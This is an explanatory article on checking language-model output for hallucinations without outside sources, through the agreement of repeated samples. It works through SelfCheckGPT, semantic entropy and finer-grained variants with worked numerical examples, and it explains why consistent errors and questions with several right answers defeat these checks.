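# Fact-checking generated text by self-consistency, without outside sources: assumptions and failure modes

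## What it means to check a text without outside sources

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers usually call this hallucination. People ordinarily check a doubtful statement by comparing it with an encyclopedia, a database or web search results. A zero-resource check tests whether a statement is true without consulting any of these. Usually, someone asks the model the same question several times and sees whether the answers agree, on the assumption that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it makes up. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to zero-resource detection.

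### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

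P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer drawn this way is called a sample. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one random choice near the start can change the rest of the answer, which is why the same question can get different replies.

A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. It raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only other candidate 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises the first to about 0.94 and 2 lowers it to about 0.67. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, which should make every answer identical.

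Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different texts for the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Both versions of the birthplace are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so a check has to compare what samples mean rather than how they are worded.

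### What the checker can see

The term zero-resource describes what a check consults. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods, sorts the field separately by how much of the model the person checking can inspect. Black-box methods use only the model's text. Grey-box methods also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. White-box methods read the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, so in practice they are mostly limited to models that their owners have released for anyone to run.

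The two distinctions are independent. A method that reads token probabilities is grey-box but can still be zero-resource. A program that looks up a chatbot's claims in a search engine is black-box but not zero-resource. A zero-resource method can also use a second language model as a judge, because a model is not a document or a database, although the second model brings in knowledge that the first may lack.

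Black-box methods matter because companies decide which model outputs their customers can see, and sometimes change those decisions. OpenAI first offered GPT-4 without token probabilities and added them later. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not provide them or let users set the temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide for software developers, lists temperature as an unsupported setting for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Users of such models can still ask the same question repeatedly, but they cannot adjust the temperature to change how much the answers vary.

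One reason to check a text without outside sources is that those sources don't cover every claim. An obscure biography or a question in a new field of research may have no reference text at all. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, which introduced the black-box version of the method, observed that a database can only settle claims about what it contains, and that nobody can maintain one for every use of a language model. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, also point to the limited scope of external resources.

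A good source is usually worth using where one exists. Manakul and colleagues tested this on biographies written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They scored each passage once against the model's other samples and once against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With their best comparison method, using the article raised the correlation with human judgements of accuracy from 0.78 to 0.86. Two weaker methods improved little or not at all. On these biographies, the zero-resource check was therefore a fairly close substitute for checking against a source.

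### From Messi to two separate claims

Manakul and colleagues explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. The first is "Lionel Messi is a …". Messi is a world-famous athlete who probably appeared many times in the model's training text, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. The second is "John Smith is a …". Here the model spreads its probability over many professions, and whichever one is sampled is likely to be wrong.

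Anyone with access to token probabilities can see directly whether a model favours one answer or spreads its probability over many. With access to text alone, one can estimate this by sampling, because the share of samples that contain a given answer approaches the model's probability for it as the number of samples grows. If the model gives "footballer" a probability of 0.95 as one person's profession, two samples will agree about 90 per cent of the time. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over twenty professions for John Smith, two samples will agree 5 per cent of the time.

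The example is a little too simple. Many men are named "John Smith", and some of them are carpenters, so part of the spread in the samples comes from the vagueness of the question and would remain however much the model had learned. The example also goes from facts to samples, whereas a person using the check has to go from samples to facts. It helps to write down the two directions separately.

1. If the model knows the answer, the samples agree.
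2. If the samples agree, the answer is true.

The Messi sentence supports the first claim, which is close to true by definition if "knows" just means that the model puts most of its probability on the right answer. The first claim implies that when samples disagree, the model does not know the answer. But if the model does not know, the samples may disagree or may all give the same wrong answer. The second claim therefore requires a further premise, that samples disagree whenever an answer is false. Manakul and colleagues state this premise as the other half of their idea, but they say only that it is likely, and the John Smith sentence merely illustrates it.

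This assumption may not always hold, because training on text raises the probability of whatever continuation is common in that text, true or not. If most of the sources repeat a popular misconception, it gets the high probability, and the samples will agree on it just as they agree on Messi's profession. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, object that methods of this kind "implicitly equate consistency with correctness". Checks that search a model's output for contradictions have a related weakness, since many factual errors produce none, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes.

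The second claim may only need to hold as a tendency, and Joo and colleagues found in their experiments that models answer consistently when they are right and inconsistently when they are wrong. But how reliably agreement indicates truth also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If samples agree on 90 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones, and 50 out of 100 answers are true, the samples agree on 55 answers, of which 45, or 82 per cent, are true. If the questions are harder and only 10 answers in 100 are true, the samples agree on 27, of which only 9 are true. Two thirds of the answers that pass the check are then false, even though the rates of agreement for true and false answers are the same as before.

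### The four outcomes

A statement is either true or false, and the samples either agree on it or vary, which gives four possible results.

| | Samples agree | Samples vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | The check rightly passes it | False alarm |
| **Statement is false** | Missed error | The check rightly flags it |

A false alarm is a true statement that the check flags as false. Questions with more than one good answer make false alarms more likely, which is why *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) considers consistency checks unsuited to such questions. A missed error is a false statement that the check passes as true. Missed errors are arguably worse, because they give the reader another reason to believe something false.

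Samples can agree to different degrees, so whoever runs the check must choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more false statements but also flags more true ones. No cut-off can catch a false statement that appears in every sample without also flagging the true statements that do, because they all get the same score.

A consistency check thus treats two kinds of wrong answer differently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked repeatedly in identical words, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. The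 method is limited because variation casts doubt on every answer to the question, so the check flags the correct "G12C" along with the wrong "G12D".

A self-consistent error, a term from Tan and colleagues, is a wrong answer that the model gives with the same meaning in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues had already distinguished such errors from confabulations. They attribute these errors to false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or training that rewarded a misleading answer. Because such errors occur, they state that their method "does not guarantee factuality."

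Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on how strict the test is. Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and required all of them to match the model's temperature-zero answer. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 on each draw would pass that test less than half the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power is 0.46), but with five draws it would pass about three times in four. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature will move some errors out of the self-consistent group without making the model more accurate.

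### How researchers score a detector

Most studies measure how well a detector ranks answers from least to most suspect, which avoids having to choose a cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

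In a small example, five answers each have a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the two right ones score 0.3 and 0.2. This makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than both right ones, so four pairs are ranked correctly. The wrong answer at 0.1 scores lower than both right ones, so the other two pairs are ranked incorrectly. The AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which is four sixths, or 0.67.

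The other common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the detector flags. To calculate the area, one goes down the list from the most suspect answer, notes the precision at each wrong answer, and averages these values. In the example, the first two answers are wrong, so precision is 1 at each. The third wrong answer comes last, when the detector has flagged all five answers, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The average of 1, 1 and 0.6 is 0.87.

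The same detector on the same answers scores 0.67 by one measure and 0.87 by the other. The second figure is higher mainly because guessing also scores higher on that measure. A random ranking has an expected precision equal to the share of wrong answers, here 0.6. Published scores also depend on this baseline. In the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues used, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained something false, so a random detector would have a precision-recall area of 73 out of 100. Their best method scored 93 at finding these sentences. The same method scored 67 at finding the true sentences, for which the random baseline is 27.

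AUROC does not change with the proportion of wrong answers in this way, but it does depend on what kind of wrong answers a test contains. Farquhar and colleagues counted every mistake in their evaluations, including consistent errors that their method was not meant to catch, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is true cannot discount consistent errors this way. In the five-answer example, the AUROC is below 1 only because one wrong answer scored 0.1, as a self-consistent error would. If all three wrong answers had scored 0.1, the AUROC would be 0.

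## How repeated samples are drawn, compared and scored

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks a passage one sentence at a time. Researchers have since changed most of its parts but still compare new methods with it.

### Drawing the samples

The check starts from a passage that a model has already written, called the main response. Manakul and colleagues generated theirs at temperature 0, then drew twenty samples from the same prompt at temperature 1. Each sample is a complete passage, which the model writes without the main response in its context.

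The checker compares each sentence of the main response with every sample and averages the results. In most versions, this gives the sentence a score from 0 to 1, where a score near 0 means that the samples support it and a score near 1 means that they do not. The checker scores only the sentences in the main response, so it does not detect omissions. If all twenty samples mention a prison term that the main response leaves out, the scores stay the same.

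### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Two passages about the same person rarely use the same wording or order, so the difficult step is deciding whether a sentence agrees with a sample. Manakul's group tried five ways to decide this.

One method uses BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are. A small language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and BERTScore compares the lists. For each sample, the checker finds the sentence most similar to the one under test, then averages the twenty similarities and subtracts the average from 1. But two sentences can be nearly identical by this measure and still contradict each other, as "She was born in 1912" and "She was born in 1914" do. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes the same weakness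 in methods that represent a whole sentence as one list of numbers.

The question-answering version gets closer to the facts. One program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers each question after reading the main response, and again after reading each sample. The checker counts the matches and mismatches and combines them like this:

score = 4^mismatches / (4^matches + 4^mismatches)

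The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and a few assumptions. The sentence is initially as likely to be true as false. Each sample's answer matches with probability 0.8 if the sentence is true and differs with probability 0.8 if it is false. The samples are independent once the truth of the sentence is fixed. With seven matches and three mismatches, the probability that the sentence is false is 64 / (16,384 + 64), or about 0.004, whereas the proportion of mismatches is 0.3.

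The second 0.8 quantifies the premise that false statements vary. Manakul and colleagues chose this value rather than measuring it, and it is badly wrong for a self-consistent error. Ten matches out of ten give a score of about one in a million whether the sentence is true or false. The formula also did slightly worse than plain counting until they gave less weight to questions that a sample's text could not answer.

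A much cheaper version only counts words. It pools the words of the main response and all the samples, works out each word's share of the pool, and scores a sentence by its rarest word:

score = the largest value of −ln(share of the pool) among the words of the sentence

This score can exceed 1. If a name or date in the sentence rarely appears in the samples, its share is tiny and the score is high. This version needs no second model, yet it beat BERTScore and question answering on most measures.

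The remaining two versions ask directly whether a sample supports the sentence. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Researchers have trained small models, called natural language inference classifiers, to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The classifier gives each label a raw score z, and the checker turns two of the three into a probability of contradiction:

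P(contradiction | sentence, sample) = exp(z_contradiction) / (exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_contradiction))

score = (1/N) × the sum of P(contradiction | sentence, sample) over the N samples

If the raw scores are 2 for contradiction and −1 for entailment, the probability of contradiction is 7.39 / (0.37 + 7.39), or 0.95. Because the formula leaves out the neutral label, a sample that never mentions the fact can still push the score up or down.

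In the prompt version, a large language model takes the classifier's place. It receives one sample as context and one sentence, and has to answer yes or no to the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5:

score = (1/N) × the sum of these values over the N samples

If a yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unusable reply as 0.5, then fourteen yeses, five noes and one unusable reply give a score of 5.5 / 20, or 0.275. GPT-3 gave a usable reply 98 per cent of the time, but smaller models failed at the task. Checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each takes 38,160 questions, which cost about $200 with GPT-3 in 2023 and about $20 with ChatGPT.

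The score depends on the model used as judge as well as on the samples. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT judge the same 7,632 pairs of sentence and sample, and the two models gave different answers on 1,405 pairs (18 per cent). With four samples per passage, the scores' correlation with human judgements was 0.73 when GPT-3 judged its own text and 0.76 when ChatGPT judged it.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

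To test the five versions, the researchers needed passages with known errors. They picked 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, using only the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects. They then had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject.

Annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences, judging 761 to be invented outright, 631 to contain some false information and 516 to be accurate. The main test counts the first two groups, 73 per cent of the sentences, as non-factual. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, the worse label was used. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual or non-factual was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

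The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, with the score of a random ranking at the head of each column. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label. The bottom row shows, for comparison, a grey-box method that scores a sentence by the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its tokens.

| Method | Finding false sentences (random 72.96) | Finding outright inventions, harder test (random 29.72) | Finding true sentences (random 27.04) | Correlation by passage |
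|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 0.57 |

The prompt version scored highest on every measure, and entailment was close behind on most of them with far less computation. Both beat the grey-box method, although they use less information about the model. Using token probabilities from another model, the open LLaMA-30B, did not work well, and the correlation with human judgements never rose above 0.36.

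The score of 93.42 for finding false sentences makes the method look better than it is, mainly because random guessing would already score about 73. The prompt version gained 20 of the 27 points between guessing and a perfect score. For finding true sentences, where guessing would score about 27, it gained 40 of a possible 73. The score for true sentences matters more to someone who uses the check to decide what to believe. Averaged over the ranking, about a third of the sentences picked as true were false.

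The test also contains many easy cases. In 32 of the passages GPT-3 invented everything, which accounts for 276 false sentences. The harder test in the table leaves these passages out and counts only outright inventions as hits. Of its 1,632 sentences, 485 are outright inventions. The prompt version scored 53.19 on this test. That score may slightly understate its performance, because flagging a partly false sentence now counts as an error, and the method isn't designed to separate partly false sentences from wholly false ones.

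The experiment that replaced the samples with the opening of the real Wikipedia article supports the same conclusion. The prompt version's correlation with human judgements rose clearly, but its score for finding false sentences, the headline measure, rose only from 93.42 to 93.59. This measure therefore hardly differs between a check with a source and a check without one. On the harder test, the score rose from 53.19 to 65.26. A fuller source would probably raise it further, since one opening paragraph omits much of what a biography might say.

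These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 was the strongest model available when the annotators worked, and the 73 per cent error rate is specific to that model and those subjects. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, reran the prompt version on the same biographies with a newer judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and it scored almost the same, 93.60. They then built a second collection, FavaMultiSamples, from questions on a wide range of subjects, in which only about 22 per cent of the sentences are false. There the prompt version scored 46.91 and the entailment version 32.58, against 21.70 for random guessing. The prompt version covered 76 per cent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on the biographies but 32 per cent on the new collection, so the lower base rate of false sentences explains only part of the drop.

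Results from different papers are hard to compare because, as Li and colleagues point out, researchers test their detectors with different models, prompts and sampling settings. Even in their own benchmark, which applies one protocol to 17 datasets, a detector's performance depended on both the task and the model that wrote the answers.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT gives a score to a statement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a score for a question, which measures how widely a model's answers to it spread. They started from entropy, the standard measure of spread in a set of probabilities:

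entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. It is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural.

When applied to text, this formula can overstate a model's uncertainty because the model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer. Suppose that, asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90 per cent of its probability on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy gives 0.33, which is the semantic entropy.

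To compute semantic entropy, one first samples several answers to the question and sorts them into clusters by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one ("born in Vienna" entails "born in Austria") without meaning the same. A classifier judges entailment, and it reads each answer together with the question because "Paris" alone is not a claim. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster, assuming that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 of the model's answers by hand to test the clustering, and the classifier was right about 93 per cent of the time on one dataset and 96 per cent on the other.

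The last step computes the entropy over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −(sum over clusters c of P(c) ln P(c))

In the grey-box version, P(c) is calculated by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the cluster. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to get lower probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method further in 2024, therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, and rescale the cluster probabilities so that they sum to 1. They concede that this averaging has little theoretical justification. Their black-box version, discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well using the share of samples that fall into the cluster as P(c).

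The 2023 experiments sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the ten answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83.

The contrast was weaker on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in front of it. The ten sampled answers had an average of 1.3 distinct meanings when the model was right and 1.8 when it was wrong. Because the number of meanings is always a whole number, an average of 1.8 implies that all ten answers had the same meaning for at least a fifth of the questions the model got wrong. Some of these cases may be scoring faults, since Kuhn and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, but the rest are errors that no measure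 of spread can detect.

### The 2024 results and what they claim

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on each of six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some questions came with passages containing the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's real answer. They used GPT-3.5 to judge which answers entailed each other and GPT-4 to compare the real answer with the reference.

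Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, and its mean stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Naive entropy, which does not cluster the wordings, had a mean of 0.691. Showing a model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true gave 0.698.

Semantic entropy improves on naive entropy when the wording of the answers varies but the meaning does not. When asked which sector of construction refineries and power stations belong to, LLaMA 2 named the industrial sector every time but worded each answer differently, so naive entropy would have flagged the answer. When asked for the function of the protein STARD10, the model gave a different function each time, and both measures were high. Semantic entropy can also fail when the clustering separates answers that a reader would accept as the same.

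Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, but they argue that these are a main category of the mistakes models make. Their evidence is that semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on the models' internal states, which scored only 0.687 even though it could in principle have learned to spot other kinds of error too. This argument is fairly weak, because a simple classifier with 400 training examples per task may have missed consistent errors even if they were common.

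### One set of samples, two scores

To see how the two scores differ, suppose a passage gives a chemist's year of birth as 1912, and that of ten samples, seven also give 1912, two give 1914 and one gives 1921.

The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT checks whether each sample supports the sentence "She was born in 1912". Three of the ten samples do not, so the score is 0.3. The score would have been 0.8 if the passage had said 1914, and 0.9 if it had said 1921.

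Discrete semantic entropy sorts the same samples into three clusters, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

With ten samples, the value can range from 0 to ln 10, or 2.30, which it reaches when all ten differ. The result of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever year the passage gave. A reader can use it directly to judge whether to trust the model on this subject, but not to judge whether 1912 is more likely to be correct than 1921.

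Unlike the prompt score, the entropy depends on how the dissenting samples are distributed. If all three dissenting samples had given 1914, the prompt score for 1912 would still be 0.3, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because the samples would contain two different years instead of three.

If all ten samples give 1912, every sample supports the sentence and the prompt score is 0. The samples form one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is also 0. Neither calculation uses the chemist's real year of birth, so both scores are 0 whether or not she was born in 1912.

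### Turning a long text into questions

Semantic entropy suits questions with short answers. A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs about the same person seldom make the same ones, so clustering whole paragraphs would put nearly every sample in its own cluster. Regenerating one sentence at a time has a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that a new version of a sentence might discuss the person's family where the original discussed a profession. The samples then differ because more than one topic could plausibly come next, even though the model may state the facts correctly on each.

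One method turns the text back into questions. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer. The model that wrote the paragraph then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The checker computes the entropy of these three answers and the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

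Four answers can be grouped in only five ways, so each question yields one of five entropy values. In the birth-year example, the answers to a question might be 1912, 1912 and 1914. Counting the original claim, three answers agree and one differs, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If the answers to each of the other five questions were unanimous, the average for the claim would be only 0.09. A badly aimed question can thus dilute the signal from a good one, and Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors in the procedure.

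The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The procedure called for 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in all. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, and if more than half the replies to a question said that the answer was unknown or unavailable, the procedure set the uncertainty to its maximum. It also used a looser clustering rule, which counted two answers as the same if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The procedure separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small, though, with only 21 people and one model.

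*IUQ* (2026) describes a similar procedure for long answers, in which the same model writes the text, splits it into claims and questions itself about each one. Splitting is often imperfect. For example, one claim in the paper, that a man named Nobuhiro was born in 1976 in Osaka, Japan, still contains two facts. Asking several questions about each claim partly compensates, because one question can cover the year and another the city.

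### Scoring single facts

The same problem affects SelfCheckGPT. If a sentence gives a year of birth, a city and a profession and the samples dispute only the year, a sentence score cannot show which part is in doubt. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore score single facts. A language model reduces the main response to triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). It then extracts triples from each sample, using the same list of names and relations so that matching facts look alike. The simplest score is a frequency:

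score of a fact = 1 − (samples that contain the fact / all samples)

For the chemist's year of birth this gives 0.3 again. In another version, the language model classifies each sample as supporting the fact or not, without first splitting the sample into triples. Sawczyn and colleagues give a whole sentence the highest score among its facts, since one false fact makes the sentence false.

The fact-level check did not improve the detection of false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies. Its best version scored 92.45, against 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT with the same judge. It did improve the detection of false facts. GPT-4o labelled 5,488 facts by comparing them with the real Wikipedia biographies, and on these the fact-level check scored 93.41, against 86.18 for SelfCheckGPT and 65.79 for random scores. SelfCheckGPT was at a disadvantage in this comparison because each fact could only be given the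 average score of the sentences it appeared in.

More precise flags also help when a model tries to correct a text. Sawczyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o the flawed biographies and asked it to correct them without any source. With no flags, 23 per cent of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25 per cent, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31 per cent. Even with the list of suspect facts, most of the text was still false, perhaps because flagging a date as doubtful does not supply the right one.

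*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) also favours checking key facts rather than sentences. On questions from the WebQA dataset, answered by Llama-3.1-8B, its method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT. It took about 9 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT with twenty samples took 14.

It is less clear that the more elaborate methods earn their extra steps. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared four families of checks within one framework. The simplest family compares each claim directly with every complete sample. Another splits the samples into claims too and looks for the closest match in each. A third turns claims into questions, as Farquhar's group did. The last draws a network that links every claim to the samples that entail it,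 and scores a claim by how central it is in the network. Checking claims generally worked better than checking sentences. Among the methods for claims, the simplest did as well as the others or better:

confidence in a claim = (1/N) × the sum over samples of P(the sample entails the claim)

This is close to the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, but it inverts the score, checks claims instead of sentences, and includes the neutral label in the calculation. Bouchard and colleagues also found that dropping low-confidence claims made long answers considerably more factual. The simplest method also has the practical advantage of needing no new questions or answers once the samples exist. Li and colleagues found that collecting the evidence often accounts for most of a detector's running cost.

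### Scoring single words

A still finer check marks the exact words that are wrong. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) describe one in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built for a competition in which systems had to mark the false stretches of answers in 14 languages. For each token of the answer, their program finds the corresponding token in every sample and measures how similar the two are. It marks the token as false if the median similarity falls below a threshold.

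The competition scored each method by the overlap between the text it marked as false and the text human annotators marked, as a share of all the text that either marked. On the ten languages with labelled examples for setting the threshold, the self-consistency check averaged 40.9 per cent. Marking every character as false would have scored 37.5 per cent, and asking GPT-4o-mini to point out the errors scored 51.7 per cent. On the four languages without such examples, the check scored 28.1 per cent, against 26.9 per cent for marking everything. Wastl and colleagues conclude that the method depends heavily on a threshold set separately for each model. The check did better on answers from models with more than 8 billion parameters, where it usually beat GPT-4o-mini.

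### Replacing all-or-nothing clusters

Semantic entropy's clustering assumes that two answers either mean the same or do not, but real answers often fall in between. "In 1998", "in October 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" are compatible but not equivalent, and a classifier may label some of these pairs equivalent and others not. The usual procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster, so these inconsistent labels can make the number of clusters depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

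Li and Du remove this dependence by giving every pair of answers a degree of similarity between 0 and 1. They multiply two measures, the resemblance between the sentences as lists of numbers and the strength of entailment in both directions, and take the square root of the product. An answer can then belong partly to several groups at once. They also replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting, the order α:

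Rényi entropy = ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. A higher α gives the most common meanings more weight relative to rare ones. As an illustration, applying the formula with an α of 2 to the plain shares in the birth-year example gives −ln(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.62 instead of 0.80, because the single answer of 1921 now counts for very little. Li and Du apply the formula to a matrix that describes the groups, and report more stable estimates than earlier versions of semantic entropy, especially with few samples or an unreliable classifier. When every sample is the same, there is only one group, and the result is zero for any α.

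## Why correct statements can fail the check

Even when a model has learned a fact, it often does not give it in every sample. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each trivia question and found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings among them, even where the model was right. Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It can also come from the question, differences in how much detail the samples include, or errors in the program that compares them.

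### Questions with several right answers

If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, "camel", "scorpion" and "fennec fox" are all correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why agreement can fall as a model learns more. A model that knows N such animals and has no preference among them gives each a probability of 1/N. Two samples then agree with probability 1/N, and the semantic entropy is ln N, so each additional animal the model learns makes its correct answers look more doubtful.

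To measure the effect, researchers took questions with known lists of answers, had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways, and had people check the results. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts anything on the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers gave 539 of these triplets to five models and measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved as they discarded the most suspect ones. A score of 0 means no better than random discarding, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. All 16 methods tested did worse on questions with several right answers. The models answered both kinds about equally well, so difficulty does not explain the drop.

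When a question was vague, the models almost never asked what it meant. They usually picked one reading and answered it, and their answers varied less than their wrong answers to clear questions. Because the experiment counted any answer to a vague question as an error, its vague questions could produce only missed errors, not false alarms.

When a vague question makes samples disagree, asking a clearer one can show whether the model knows the answer. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads the conflicting answers and judges whether they stem from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. Clarification greatly reduced uncertainty for the questions the second model judged unclear, but had little effect where knowledge was missing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also reports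 that a signal of ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, although its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

The samples alone cannot settle the matter, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers, p, with a reference set of probabilities, p*, which says how likely each right answer should be:

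cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The Kullback–Leibler divergence represents what the model has failed to learn, and is zero when the model matches the reference distribution p* exactly. If a question has only one right answer, p* has zero entropy and the divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. In that case, widely spread samples guarantee a large divergence, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability.

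This guarantee disappears when a question has several right answers. For example, one question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). The reference probabilities, based on counts in Wikipedia, are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that answers in exactly these proportions has an entropy of 1.1 nats and a divergence of zero from the reference. If a model spread its answers in the same proportions over three candidates and only the last was right, its divergence would be −ln 0.29, or 1.24. Any score computed only from the spread of the answers would be the same in both cases.

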